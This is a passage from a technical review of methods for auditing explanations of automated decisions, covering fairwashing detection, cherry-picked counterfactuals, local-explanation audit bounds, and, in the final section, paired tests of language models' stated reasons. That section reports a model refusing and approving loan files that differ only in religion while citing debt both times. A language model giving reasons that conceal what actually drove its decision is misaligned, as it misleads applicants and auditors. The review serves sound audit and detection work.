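|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.101 to 0.170 | 0.164 to 0.261 |
| Adult | 0.128 to 0.154 | 0.148 to 0.213 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.033 to 0.053 | 0.034 to 0.059 |

On Bank Marketing, strong and slight fairwashing are almost indistinguishable. No single cut-off suits all three datasets, because 0.1 is below every average for slight fairwashing on COMPAS and above every average for strong fairwashing on Bank Marketing.

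Shamsabadi and colleagues do not report how many fairwashed surrogates a given cut-off would catch or how many honest ones it would wrongly flag. Their results therefore show that the divergence tends to move in the right direction, but not how often an auditor would judge correctly.

The people in the tests were also a random sixth of each dataset, whereas real complainants are mostly people who were refused. If the model approved none of them, the auditor cannot calculate T, so the records need to include people whom the company approved.

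### A decision-maker who knows the test

Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered a company that knows about FRAUD-Detect and its cut-off. For cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.2, they searched for the fairest-looking logistic regression that would keep high fidelity and still pass FRAUD-Detect.

In one example, an AdaBoost model trained on the COMPAS data had a gap of 0.214. With a cut-off of 0.2, the company could present a surrogate with no gap and pass the test. With a cut-off of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that passed had a gap of 0.107, so the company could still hide half of the model's gap.

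They conclude that the test is robust against an informed company, but this depends on a strict cut-off. For the same kind of model and surrogate, the average divergence at 5% fairwashing was 0.101, so a cut-off of 0.1 would flag roughly half of the surrogates that hide almost nothing. Raising the cut-off to 0.2 would avoid flagging most of them, but would let an informed company hide everything.

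The results on Adult are weaker evidence of robustness because the search did not find the fairest surrogate that could pass. A company with a better search method might find a fairer one that also passes.

### Honest surrogates that look manipulated

Honest surrogates often fit some groups worse than others, especially small ones. A simple surrogate can use only a few rules, and minimising its total errors tends to select rules that work for the majority. For example, a surrogate could make 72 errors among 900 people in the majority and 28 among 100 people in the minority. Its overall fidelity would be 90%, but it would be 92% for the majority and only 72% for the minority.

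The errors can also fall in the direction expected from fairwashing. Suppose the model applies a harsher rule to the minority, and a small decision tree captures only the majority's rule. Most of the tree's errors in the minority will then be approvals of people the model refused, which makes the lender look fairer than it is even though nobody intended that.

In experiments by Shamsabadi and colleagues, honest surrogates were usually somewhat fairer than the models they imitated, which they suggest is because the surrogates had limited capacity. Popoola and Sheppard's survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), cites earlier evidence that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) accepts large differences in fidelity between groups as a possible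 sign of fairwashing, but notes that some difference is inevitable with an imperfect surrogate.

Chance adds to the problem when a group is small. Suppose the records include only 20 minority applicants whom the model approved, and the surrogate has a 10% error rate in every group. It has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of making no error on those 20 people. The minority's rate of wrong refusals is then zero, and if that rate is in the denominator of the formula, the divergence is infinite and the auditor would accuse the company whatever the cut-off. Some of Shamsabadi and colleagues' runs produced infinite values in this way.

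If 90 of 100 lenders were honest and 12% of the honest ones failed the test for this reason alone, the auditor would make about 11 false accusations and at most 10 correct ones.

As a precaution, an auditor can fit several honest surrogates of the same type and size as the company's to the same decisions, and calculate their divergences. If they range from 0.15 to 0.25, a value of 0.22 for the official surrogate is not suspicious. The auditor could also use these divergences to set a cut-off with a known rate of false accusations. A value far outside the range would still not prove intent, since the company might have fitted its surrogate carelessly or used different data.

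### Training a classifier to recognise manipulation

In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues suggested that, given enough pairs of honest and fairwashed surrogates, it might be possible to train a classifier to tell them apart using patterns such as low fidelity in certain subgroups. Nobody appears to have published such a classifier for surrogates.

The closest work concerns explanations of individual decisions. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022) used neural networks to sort movie reviews by sentiment and scientific abstracts by subject, and explained the outputs with GradCAM, which can give each word a relevance score. They then altered some explanations by setting the scores of selected words to zero or multiplying every score by a random factor. A second neural network received the text, the decision and the explanation, and learned from labelled examples which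 combinations were deceptive.

The detector's accuracy exceeded 90% when the explanations had been strongly manipulated, but was rarely above 60% when the manipulation was very slight, and guessing would give 50%. The detector was also trained and tested on the same kinds of manipulation. An auditor would have few confirmed examples of real deception to train it on, and a company could choose a kind that was not in the training data.

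People did poorly on a related task. Schneider and colleagues showed participants movie reviews with either the model's real output or a false one, each with an explanation that supported it, and asked whether the classification was correct. Average agreement on a 1-to-5 scale was 3.74 for the real outputs and 3.58 for the false ones.

They also prove a result about omitted reasons that suits audits of many cases. If two cases differ only in one feature that the explanations leave out, and they received different decisions, then the feature must have mattered. For the lender that refuses everyone in one district, the evidence would be two applicants with identical files except for their addresses. The more cases an auditor has, the more likely it is that such a pair exists. (This assumes that the file contains everything the model used.)

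Their other detection method needs no labelled examples. The auditor trains many models to imitate the recorded decisions, explains the decisions with each one, and checks whether the official explanations are unusually far from the average. With 35 imitation models, this method reliably detected even small omissions. It reliably detected random changes to the scores only when the changes were large, up to 80% in either direction. Detection was harder when the imitation models differed in design as well as training data, because their honest explanations then varied more.

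The published formula for this test needs a correction. It should use a standard deviation to measure how much honest explanations vary, but it divides by the number of models instead of the square root of that number. With 35 models, the result is almost six times too small. If the distances are normally distributed, an auditor using the printed formula with a 5% cut-off would flag more than three quarters of honest explanations.

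### Checking explanations against real cases

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more recent measure, AXE, for comparing explanations that name the most important features in a decision. If the explanation for a refusal names income, the auditor finds the applicants with the most similar incomes, ignoring everything else in their files, and predicts the decision from the decisions they received. The score is the share of decisions the auditor predicts correctly this way. AXE needs only recorded cases and decisions.

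The tests of AXE used models that hide their use of race or sex from LIME or SHAP, like those in the *Rule of Thumb* tests. The ten set-ups were based on German credit records, the COMPAS data and crime data from US communities. Each compared explanations that named the protected feature with explanations that named a harmless decoy.

AXE scored the true explanations higher every time, at 0.955 to 1.000 compared with 0.680 to 0.765 for the decoys. Two older measures are based on how much the model's output changes when features are altered. One ranked the true explanation first in seven of the ten set-ups and the other in three. Both measures depend on artificial cases much like the ones LIME and SHAP use, so the same trick can fool them.

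The models relied entirely on the protected feature, as in Zhou and Joachims's experiment. An auditor who saw only a decoy's score of 0.765 might still accept the explanation, and would discover the problem only by scoring race as a rival explanation. Rawal, Fu and colleagues do not propose a cut-off score.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) revisits this test and includes the original discriminatory model alongside the two versions that fool LIME and SHAP. All three models base their decisions on the same feature, so a good measure should score the same explanation highest for each. AXE again scored the correct explanation above the others.

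None of these methods helps if the decisions are unreliable. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) uses "fairwashing" more broadly, to include platforms manipulating audits in which the auditor queries the model. FRAUD-Detect and AXE can avoid this manipulation by using decisions that people received before the audit began, provided the auditor gets those decisions from the people who received them or can check the company's records against their own.

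## Pooling the explanations given to many people: how much data an audit needs

People who receive automated decisions can check the explanations they are given by comparing cases. Suppose a lender tells one applicant that it refuses everyone with an income below 30,000 dollars and two missed payments. Other applicants who fit this description can test the claim against their own decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many cases a group of applicants, or a regulator acting for them, would need for such an audit. The number depends mainly on how many people each explanation covers. If every explanation covers at least a tenth of all applicants, a few thousand cases may be enough. If some cover only one applicant in a billion, the audit would need more cases than there are people in the world.

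The auditor in this setting has a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, but cannot submit queries or see the model.

### Regions, rules and errors

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation of the decision on a case x as a pair (Rₓ, gₓ). The region Rₓ is a set of possible cases that includes x, and gₓ is a simple rule that predicts the output for any case in the region. In the letter above, the region is everyone with a low income and two missed payments, and the rule is "refuse".

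Anchors produces explanations of this kind. LIME also fits the definition, as do gradient-based methods, which measure how quickly the output changes with each feature. For LIME and gradient-based methods, the rule is a linear formula that holds in a ball around the applicant. The ball is only implicit, so an auditor would have to ask the organisation how large it is.

The *local loss* is the share of cases in the region for which the rule is wrong:

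L(x) = Pr[ gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in Rₓ ]

If the rule predicts the applicant's output for everyone in the region, as in Anchors, the local loss is 1 minus the local sufficiency. In the earlier sufficiency example with ten loan applications, the local loss is 2/6, or 0.33, for "has debts" and 1/7, or 0.14, for "has a stable job".

The auditor then chooses a tolerance γ, which is one kind of cut-off, and estimates the share of cases whose loss reaches it:

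L_γ = Pr[ L(x) ≥ γ ]

With a tolerance of 0.2, this share is 0.4, because only the four applicants with the reason "has debts" have a higher loss. With a tolerance of 0.1, it is 1. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this measure to the average loss because a few terrible explanations can give the same average as many mediocre ones.

Locality, written λ, is the smallest share of all cases that any one explanation's region covers. It is 0.6 in the loan example, where "has debts" applies to six of the ten applicants. A region that contains only the applicant allows a perfect score, as does a reason that fits only one person. If the region contains everyone, the simple rule has to replace the entire decision system.

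### Checking one group's explanations against another group's decisions

The auditing method is straightforward:

1. Divide the cases into a test group and a comparison group.
2. For each person in the test group, find everyone in the comparison group who falls in the region of that person's explanation.
3. Skip the explanation if there are too few of them.
4. Otherwise, apply the rule to them and calculate how often it gives the wrong decision.
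5. Report the share of the explanations checked whose error rate is above the tolerance.

An auditor can check an explanation only if other people fall in its region. If the region covers one applicant in 20,000, a comparison group of 20,000 contains one such person on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

Under step 3, an organisation could hide misleading explanations by giving them very small regions. The auditor would skip these and base the reported result on the rest. The auditor should therefore also report how many explanations it skipped.

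### How many cases are enough

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg allow the audit to be imprecise in three ways. Explanations whose loss is within a factor of 1 ± ε₁ of the tolerance may count as either acceptable or unacceptable. The reported share may be wrong by ε₂. Finally, the audit may fail altogether with probability δ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the method then needs at most about this many cases:

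n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

The first term is the size of the test group and the second is the size of the comparison group. If the smallest region is half as large, the comparison group has to be twice as large.

The constants greatly affect how much data an audit needs. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2, losses between 0.15 and 0.25 may count either way, and ε₂ and δ are both 0.05. The full formula in the paper's appendix then requires about 134,000 people in the test group and 2,200 comparison cases in every region checked.

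An auditor probably needs far fewer cases. If a rule is wrong about 20% of the time, 250 comparison cases are enough to estimate its error rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A test group of 500 people would give a similar margin for the reported share. The table compares the two approaches. Its last two region sizes come from the spheres example below.

| Smallest region | Cases needed for the published guarantee | Comparison cases needed for about 250 per region |
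|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 540,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.2 million | 25,000 |
| 1 in 19,683 | 800 million | 4.9 million |
| 1 in 1.16 billion | 47 trillion | 290 billion |

Worst-case guarantees are often this loose. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) gives one for calculating explanations, a different task from auditing them. On the Adult data, that guarantee would require about 10¹¹ samples, although about 1,000 were enough in practice.

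### Why a cleverer method does not help much

An auditor with only one or two comparison cases per region might hope to combine weak evidence from thousands of explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this cannot work in general. For any auditing method, there is a decision system with Anchors-style explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the auditor has no more than

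n = c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases. Here ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, while c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the number of cases is again almost inversely proportional to locality.

In a simple example, every explanation from company A is wrong for 20% of the people it covers, while half of company B's explanations are always right and half are wrong for 40%. With a tolerance of 0.3, all of A's explanations are acceptable but only half of B's are. If the auditor can check each explanation against only one other person, 20% of the checks fail at both companies, so the auditor can't use the failure rate to tell them apart.

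Having two people per region would help the auditor tell A from B, because both checks would fail for 4% of A's explanations and 8% of B's. But the proof uses more complicated mixtures that still look identical with two, three or more people per region. The more precision the auditor wants, the more people each region can have without revealing the difference.

The proven minimum is much lower than the numbers in the table. The appendix gives it as 1/(2592 λ^(1 − 8ε)). With ε at 0.01, that is about 84,000 cases when the smallest region covers one case in 1.16 billion, but 3 when it covers one in 19,683. The theorem therefore establishes how the requirement grows as regions shrink, but it does not rule out a modest audit when the smallest region covers one case in 19,683.

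### Three spheres

How small the regions are depends on the decision system and the type of explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the regions have to be tiny. Each case is a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature. The cases are split equally among three spheres with the same centre. The decision system refuses all the cases on the middle sphere and approves the rest.

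This decision system is easy to describe because only the distance from the centre matters. But the theorem limits any linear explanation of a decision on the outer sphere that applies within some ball. If there are d ≥ 5 features, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region, or the region covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases. With 10 features, that is about one case in 20,000. With 20 features, it is about one in 1.2 billion.

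This is because a linear rule has a flat boundary, which can closely follow a curved surface only over a small patch. In many dimensions, a small patch contains hardly any of a sphere. The patch within 30 degrees of a given point covers 7% of an ordinary sphere, but only about 0.03% of a sphere in 10 dimensions.

The published proof wrongly assumes that the patch within 60 degrees of a point is at most 3^(1−d) of the sphere. In 10 dimensions, this patch is about 6% of the sphere. The theorem is probably still correct, because the spheres are extremely close together. With 10 features, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is about three millionths of the radius. A flat boundary will almost never separate two cases that lie in the same direction from the centre, one on each of these spheres, so the explanation will almost always be wrong about one of them. This is also true in much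 smaller patches than the proof considers.

The tiny gaps also make the example artificial. A lender's decisions are unlikely to switch from approval to refusal and back when an applicant's income changes by a few millionths. The example proves that a simple decision system can require extremely small regions, but 3^(1−d) is not an estimate of region size for a real model with d features.

### Where pooled explanations can still be checked

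Groups of users without access to the model can sometimes audit its explanations, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's conclusion that they never can is too general. Their own upper bound shows that an audit is possible when the regions are large, and they accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. In the experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues, even the narrower of the two rules for the 38-year-old farm worker applied to 1,690 people in the test data, more than enough to check it.

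The pessimism is better justified for images, because an explanation that highlights individual pixels usually applies to only one natural image. The lower bound also assumes that at least one feature varies continuously, as exact income does, so it doesn't cover records made up entirely of yes-or-no answers.

Locality can make an audit look harder than it is, because it depends on the smallest region. Suppose ten regions of equal size cover 99.9% of applicants and one tiny region covers the remaining 0.1%. Getting 250 comparison cases in every region takes about 250,000 cases, but about 2,500 are enough if the auditor ignores the tiny region.

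*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise by studying how to estimate the average output in each case's region, which an auditor of Anchors needs. Its bounds depend mainly on how many cases one can choose so that none lies in another's region. In this example that number is 11, so a moderate sample keeps the average error small, even though the sample may contain nobody from the tiny region. The number is large when there are many small, separate regions, which supports the earlier negative result. The paper leaves open whether its analysis extends to linear rules such as LIME's.

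SHAP does not fit the framework because its contributions do not define a region. Günther and colleagues, from the same research group as the original result, suggest that an organisation could make such explanations more useful by guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a stated region, or by disclosing a limit on how quickly the model's output can change. They find it hard to imagine that current methods of explaining single decisions would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act without such additional information.

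A stated region would also give the auditor something to check, but the organisation would still choose the region's size. A regulator could require every explanation to cover a minimum share of cases, say 1%. Some explanations would then become less accurate, but the auditor could measure by how much.

Even a successful audit would not prove that the explanations are honest. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say a low loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient. For example, the lender that refuses everyone in one district could look for a combination of income, rent and credit history that occurs only there. A letter citing this combination would have a local loss of 0, because the lender did refuse everyone with that combination, but it would hide the real reason.

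### XAudit: explanations that the auditor can trust

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) reach a much more optimistic result by instead asking how much explanations speed up an audit, assuming the explanations are true. Their auditor can also submit invented cases.

The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a feature, such as the applicant's district. It is sensitive if two cases that differ only in the district receive different outputs. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of such cases. If the outputs differ for 1% of all such pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one with different outputs.

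A single query is enough for a linear model if the counterfactual explanation is the closest possible case with the opposite output. The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the changes are proportional to the model's weights. If a lender's score is 3 × income − 4 × debt, the closest approved case to a refused applicant has the same district, with income higher and debt lower in the ratio 3 to 4. If the district had any weight, it would change too.

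Other explanations help less reliably. In the worst case, Anchors explanations of a linear model give the auditor no more information than the outputs do, but on the Adult data, typical Anchors explanations cut the number of queries needed to reconstruct the model by more than half. Yadav and colleagues also tested a decision tree with 1,030 nodes, trained on credit data and explained by its paths. They needed 54 queries on average to find that the model used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

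These results assume that the auditor knows the type of model and that the outputs and explanations are truthful. A single query is enough for a linear model because its weights are the same everywhere, so what the auditor learns from one case applies to all cases. For a more complicated model, a counterfactual explanation may describe only the part of the decision boundary near one applicant.

An ordinary rejection letter would not be enough either. Lenders tend to suggest changes that applicants can make, such as reducing their debts, so a letter that omits the district is no evidence that the district has no weight.

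Yadav and colleagues also consider dishonest answers. If the organisation answers every query using a model other than its real one, the auditor cannot detect it, so they suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can test them, but this may take more queries than the explanations save. By their formula, checking the stated accuracy of a single Anchors rule to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 cases. That is far more than the 300 random pairs, so they recommend doing without explanations when the organisation is likely to lie.

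An auditor can easily test a counterfactual explanation by submitting the case it suggests, but proving that no closer case would also change the output can be computationally hard.

Knowing the type of model may also be less useful than it was in these experiments. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider a platform that shows the auditor one model and later switches to another that gives the same answers to the auditor's past queries. They prove that if the platform's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing queries can estimate demographic parity better than random sampling. They did not study explanations, so this does not contradict the result for linear models. But many modern models are nearly that flexible, and Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators should have more than the right to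 submit queries.

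## Selecting among many valid counterfactual explanations

A lender can mislead applicants without telling them anything false. In XAudit, the closest counterfactual to a refused application could expose the weights of a linear model. But most refused applications have many counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which one to send the applicant. Researchers call this *cherry-picking* when the lender sends a counterfactual that suits its own interests and withholds a better one. The justification system in the recidivism experiment selected among true group statistics in much the same way.

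Counterfactuals are harder to audit because each one describes a change that really would have altered the decision, so checking the letter against the model only confirms that the letter is accurate. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also suggests that a counterfactual may be enough to satisfy the GDPR.

### Three true letters

Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's income, subtracts their debts (both in thousands of dollars), gives men 5 extra points and approves everyone who has at least 20. A woman who earns 28,000 dollars and owes 12,000 has 16 points, so the lender refuses her. It could truthfully write any of these:

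- "With 4,000 dollars more income, you would have got the loan."
- "With 4,000 dollars less debt, you would have got the loan."
- "If you were a man, you would have got the loan."

The lender can justify not sending the letter about sex because the applicant can't act on it. DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals, makes this omission easy by letting the user list the features that may change. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, point out that if the list leaves out sensitive features, the explanations will never reveal discrimination.

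Even if a lender sent the letter about sex whenever it was true, only women with 15 to 19 points would get it. A woman with 10 points would still be refused if she were a man, although the model penalises her just as much. An auditor who counts these letters will therefore underestimate how many people the rule affects.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warned that explanations of this type give decision-makers unchecked power, because someone has to choose which features to highlight. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions, noted that one decision can have several counterfactuals and that giving people a diverse set may help them more than giving only the closest. Giving several would make selective disclosure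 harder, but the lender in the example could send both of its letters about money and still hide its rule.

Providers can also have motives other than hiding discrimination. Goethals and colleagues describe a provider whose model is fair but whose explanations are not. It tells favored applicants to request a slightly smaller loan and tells the others to increase their income by an unrealistic amount. An auditor with many explanation letters could look for this by comparing how demanding the suggested changes are for similar applicants in different groups.

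### A definition and its weak point

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* gives the first precise definition. It starts from a set of models F, a set of explanation methods 𝒜 and a quality measure u. The admissible explanations for a case x are

E(x) = { A_f(x) : f ∈ F, A ∈ 𝒜 }

which means everything that any of the methods produces for any of the models. Many methods make random choices, and a number called the seed determines them, so each seed counts as a separate method. The measure u ranks the admissible explanations, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first.

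The paper's example is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros, whose loan application has five admissible counterfactuals. The distance in the last column is the total change after scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1.

| | What would have to be true | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income 28,000, male | 2 | 1.04 |
| 2 | Income 30,000, permanent job, aged 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
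| 3 | Income 26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| 4 | Income 35,000, male, aged 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| 5 | Income 30,000, male, permanent job, aged 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

If the lender has promised to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, it must send number 1, and sending number 3 is cherry-picking. (In the paper, the lender picks number 4 to avoid mentioning gender, but number 4 changes gender too.) However, the lender could look at the list first and then announce that it chooses by distance, which selects number 3. Distance is a normal measure, so this would not look odd. Number 3 ranks first by a tiny margin because a change of sex and a change of job type both count as 1, so the ranking depends on small differences in income and age. The paper's term for hiding the real procedure behind a plausible one is *omittance*.

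The definition of cherry-picking does not depend on intent. It includes a programming error that returns the second-best explanation, but not an openly stated policy of never mentioning sex. The definition also requires the quality measure to be set before anyone sees the explanations. If the measure were whatever the lender wanted, a lender that wanted to avoid mentioning sex would always have sent the best explanation by that measure.

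### What the auditor can establish at each level of access

The paper distinguishes three levels of access. With full procedural access, the auditor has the code, data, model, settings, seeds, quality measure and tie-breaking rule, and can rerun the stated procedure to check whether each letter contains the top-ranked explanation. The auditor still can't tell whether the lender tried other procedures first and didn't disclose them.

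With partial access, the lender might, for example, share its code without the seeds, or keep the model private and only answer queries. The auditor can then search for better explanations than the official ones and will usually find some. This is weak evidence of dishonesty, because a lender that honestly ran a random method once will nearly always have missed the best result that any seed could produce.

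Applicants who pool their letters have explanation-only access. The paper proves that they cannot detect cherry-picking if there are no limits on the possible models, methods and measures, because some combination of these would justify any letter.

Applicants can find contradictions by comparing their explanations if the lender says that its model is simple. Suppose the lender claims to use a linear formula, but tells one applicant that a higher income would have led to approval and tells another that a lower income would have. A linear formula gives income a single weight, so it can't have produced both explanations. The applicants would know that the lender had misdescribed something, but not what. The law doesn't require lenders to use models this simple.

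### Ten seeds, then a hundred

The experiments used the Adult census data, a random forest and DiCE's random mode. This mode replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from the training data, then two features, then three, until the model's output changes. Running it with ten seeds gave ten explanations for each person. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, marital status or relationship (the person's role in the household).

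When the provider claimed to choose by distance, the auditor could catch it using the first ten people in the test data, because some of the reported explanations were worse than the best available. When the provider claimed to choose by the number of features changed, the auditor found no discrepancy among the same ten people. Many explanations tie on that measure, so the provider could nearly always find an equally good one that suited it. Among the first 100 people, 8 had an explanation strictly worse than the best available.

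This is less discouraging than the paper's overall conclusion that detection is extremely limited in practice. If 8% of cases show a discrepancy, a random sample of 10 has a 57% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 36 has a 95% chance. With full access, a single discrepancy proves that the provider did not follow its stated procedure, because the known seeds rule out chance.

The auditor's position is much worse without the seeds. In a larger experiment, the researchers varied the model's seed 50 times and DiCE's seed 50 times. They ran each variation once with all features open to change and once with only the non-sensitive ones, which made 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. The explanations usually had to change more features when the sensitive ones were left out. But in 25 of the 100 pairs they changed fewer, so the selective run looked better than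 the honest one.

On this measure, honest variation is about as large as the effect of selection. If the differences between paired runs are normally distributed, 25 reversals in 100 correspond to an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations of those differences. Assuming the runs in a pair vary independently, that is a little under one standard deviation of a single run. An auditor whose cut-off falsely accused 5% of honest providers would then catch only about a quarter of the selective ones.

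Results for distance and for plausibility (how closely a counterfactual resembles real people) overlapped in the same way. Switching between DiCE's modes changed the scores more than switching seeds did. Selection can even improve the scores, because a program with fewer features to try may find a good answer sooner.

These tests all look for selection indirectly, through the quality of the explanations. An auditor who can rerun the method could count how often protected features appear in the explanations, a figure the paper does not report. If they appear in 5% of explanations when the method is run honestly, the chance that 500 independent explanations contain none is less than one in 100 billion. This count would expose a provider that suppresses protected features while claiming to let every feature vary, but it would not help against one that openly leaves them out because applicants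 cannot change them.

### How far explanation methods disagree

A provider can also choose between methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* calls for principled measures for telling which explanation is reliable. According to Goethals and colleagues, most developers choose an explanation by arbitrary rules such as personal preference.

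Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the harm depends on whose interests are at stake. Engineers who are debugging their own model can benefit from several explanations. A bank that has refused a loan has an incentive to choose the one that its customer will find hardest to contest. They ran several small experiments to show how much choice it has:

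- Four methods explained the same prediction for the same person in the Adult data. The standard version of SHAP gave a large share of the credit to age, while a method that uses DiCE gave the most to capital gains.
- In the German Credit data, which has 20 features, every person had more than 100 different counterfactuals.
- For a typical person in the same data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. The two models were 76% and 74% accurate.
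- In a set of breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, and a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none.

The last two results mean that a bank can influence its explanations through its choice of model, even if someone else dictates the explanation method.

Goethals and colleagues applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one refused applicant from the Australian Credit data, which has 14 features. One algorithm found no explanation. DiCE changed only the applicant's other investments, another algorithm changed only the bank account, and WIT changed all 14 features. They conclude that a provider can get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms, but four of the features, including sex, appear only in WIT's explanation. Because WIT changed every feature, its explanation is little evidence that sex mattered. Leaving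 a feature out was much easier, since eight of the nine explanations did not mention sex.

### What a panel of methods can reveal

If an auditor runs a panel of methods and the official explanation differs from the rest, this is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest answers range from 1 changed feature to 14. Agreement does not prove honesty either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that developers can control how much explainers disagree. The aim is to help users, but an organisation could use it to make a panel agree.

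A panel of explanation methods is more useful for finding counterfactuals than for voting on them. If one method finds that changing only the applicant's sex reverses the decision, the model uses sex, no matter how many other methods point to income. When a counterfactual changes several features, including sex, the auditor can restore the applicant's original sex and rerun the model. If the approval turns back into a refusal, sex made a difference. This test requires permission to query the model, and a search that finds nothing does not prove that the model ignores sex.

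Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model should test it directly for discrimination, using data the examiner chooses, instead of relying on explanations, because the organisation has no incentive to supply explanations that reveal a problem. They also argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner could never show that an official explanation was wrong.

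Like Zhou and Joachims's audit without official explanations, direct testing can find discrimination but cannot show whether the letters misled anyone. The claim about true reasons also has limits. There may be no correct ranking of twelve features by importance, but there is a definite answer to whether a model ever changes its output when only the applicant's sex changes.

### Fixing the method in advance

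Goethals and colleagues recommend, as a short-term measure, that regulators require organisations to disclose their explanation method and its settings. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* recommends also disclosing the random seeds, the quality measure and the amount of computation. The amount of computation should be stated as a number of steps instead of a time limit, so that a faster computer doesn't change the result. If a method has to be random, the organisation should declare its seeds beforehand or combine results from several seeds.

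It matters a great deal when the organisation chooses the seed. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of mentioning the applicant's sex, independently of the others. An organisation that can choose among ten runs for each applicant will almost never have to mention it. If it must commit to one seed before 1,000 applications arrive, about 100 letters will mention sex, whichever seed it chose. A regulator could also draw the seed after the organisation hands over its code.

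Commitment does not stop the organisation from first trying many methods and settings on old cases and then committing to the most convenient. It can do the same with models, or with the reference data that SHAP and some counterfactual methods use for comparison. Bordt and colleagues show in a constructed example that changing the reference data can shift almost all the credit from one feature to another. Rerunning the committed procedure would not expose any of these choices, because it would reproduce every letter exactly.

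Both papers on manipulation therefore recommend that someone other than the provider set the standard. Goethals and colleagues propose that governments agree on which method to use in which situation, and that the people affected have a say. The cherry-picking paper suggests shared rules for each sector, such as banking, that cover both model types and explanation methods.

Such rules would still have to deal with features that applicants cannot change. One solution would be to generate two sets of explanations with the same committed method. Applicants would get counterfactuals that change only features they can control, and the auditor would get counterfactuals that could change any feature, including sex.

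## Reasons stated by language models: tests on paired cases

Counterfactual letters have a fixed form, which names a change that would have changed the decision. Organisations now also use language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to make or advise on decisions, and their output gives reasons in ordinary prose. This text may include a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The stated reasons may only justify the decision rather than explain it, because a model can write a sensible paragraph about an applicant's debts even when the decision depended on something else.

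### Why the earlier scores fail on prose

A language model almost never writes the same paragraph twice, so the estimate of consistency is about zero, as it was for the All Words explainer. Sufficiency is also hard to calculate, because a sentence such as "the debts are a concern given the size of the loan" does not make clear which other applicants it applies to.

A language model can give the same main reason for opposite decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one and approved the other. Both explanations discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model treated as an insurmountable problem in the refusal and a minor one in the approval. Neither gave religion as a reason. An auditor who sorted the explanations by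 main reason would have put both under "debt" and learned nothing about the effect of religion.

An auditor can test a model's stated reasons by changing one fact in a file and keeping everything else the same. The auditor then records whether the decision changes and checks whether the stated reasons mention that fact. Tests of this kind on language models go back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that models' explanations could leave out biases the researchers had built into the prompts. The auditor needs the right to submit queries, because real records seldom contain two people who differ in only one respect.

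### Two hundred paired job applications

Suppose an employer uses a language model to choose whom to interview. An auditor submits each of 200 applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's.

| Decisions on the two versions | Pairs | Pairs in which an explanation gives gender as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interview both | 90 | 1 |
| Interview neither | 80 | 1 |
| Interview only the woman | 22 | 2 |
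| Interview only the man | 8 | 1 |

The decision changes in 30 of the 200 pairs, or 15%. The model selects 56% of the women and 49% of the men for interviews. Gender appears as a reason in 3 of the 30 changed pairs, or 10%. The auditor counts mentions only in these 30 because the other 170 show no sign that gender affected the decision.

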